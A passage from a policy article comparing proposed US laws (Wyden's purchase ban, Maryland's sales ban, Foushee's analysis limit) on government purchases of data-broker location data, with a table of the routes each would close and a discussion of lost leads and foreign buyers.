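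Parliament also created a lighter procedure for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Officials must consider, among other things, whether those people made the data public or agreed to its publication. A broker's location file should fail that test, but the Pentagon's manual lets officials treat the same file as "publicly available" because it is for sale.

Warrants also depend on what the services tell the people who approve them. In 2023, a British tribunal found that MI5 had unlawfully held large amounts of personal data for years, and that the Home Office had failed to make adequate inquiries. Still, Britain requires someone outside the agency to approve the use of a bulk dataset, while an American intelligence agency can generally decide for itself.

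### Which routes each law would close

The table shows how one example of each kind of law would apply to the five ways around a provider's ban and to files an agency already has. The last column assumes that Congress removes the warrant condition from Foushee's amendment.

| Route | Ban on buying: Wyden's bill | Ban on selling: Maryland's law | Limit on analysis: Foushee's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
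| A contractor's report | Closed, because the ban covers derived data | Closed if the contractor needs a broker's sensitive data | Unclear if only the contractor uses the AI |
| A broker's scores or summaries | Closed | Closed if the score itself counts as sensitive data | Open if the broker did the analysis |
| A partner agency | Closed if the partner bought the data | Closed if the partner needs to buy the data | Closed only at the Pentagon |
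| Local police | Police may buy data but not pass it to federal law enforcement | Closed for data that police would have to buy | Open |
| Another company's model | Closed, because the agency lacks the data | Closed for the same reason | Closed at the Pentagon |
| Old files | Partly closed by the limits on searches | Open | Closed at the Pentagon |

Wyden's bill would close the most routes for federal law enforcement, mainly because it covers derived data and sharing between agencies. Maryland's law protects only people in that state, but a national version would also cover private buyers and local police. Either would apply no matter which AI model an agency used, unlike a ban by a single AI provider.

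### Lost leads and foreign buyers

The Biden administration strongly opposed the 2024 bill. It argued that the ban would deprive intelligence and law enforcement agencies of valuable information, that its exceptions were too narrow to work, and that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy the same data.

Agencies would lose some leads, especially when they are looking for an unknown spy and have no suspect to name in a warrant. They could ask a judge for the records of every phone near a military base, but *Chatrie* did not settle whether such geofence warrants are valid. The British system is a possible compromise because a judge can approve a search of a bulk dataset for a defined purpose without a named suspect.

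The lack of a general emergency exception in Wyden's purchase ban is a smaller problem than it seems, because the ban applies only when an agency gives something of value in exchange for the data. It would not stop a company from volunteering a kidnapped child's location for free. A drafter could still add a short emergency exception to prevent disputes over whether a regular supplier really provided the data for free.

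The public has little evidence of how many leads agencies would lose without purchased data. In his quoted answer to senators, Patel gave no examples of what the FBI had learned from its purchases, and ATF decided that Webloc did not meet its needs. An agency that wants an exception should have to show Congress, in secret if necessary, which cases it could not have solved with a court order.

A ban on purchases by US agencies would not stop a Chinese front company from buying Americans' locations, but Congress and the Justice Department have begun to restrict foreign sales separately. A 2024 law forbids data brokers to sell Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or companies those countries control. A Justice Department rule that took effect in 2025 also restricts bulk transfers to several countries, and the threshold for precise location data is only 1,000 devices.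 A front company may still evade these restrictions by hiding its owners, which is a reason to restrict sales to all buyers.

The American government can also arrest or deport people in the United States, which a foreign buyer usually cannot do. A foreign intelligence service could use the same data to blackmail people or locate soldiers, so the law needs to address both dangers. The rule on foreign transfers exempts the US government's official business, so it does not stop American agencies from buying the data it is meant to keep from foreign rivals.
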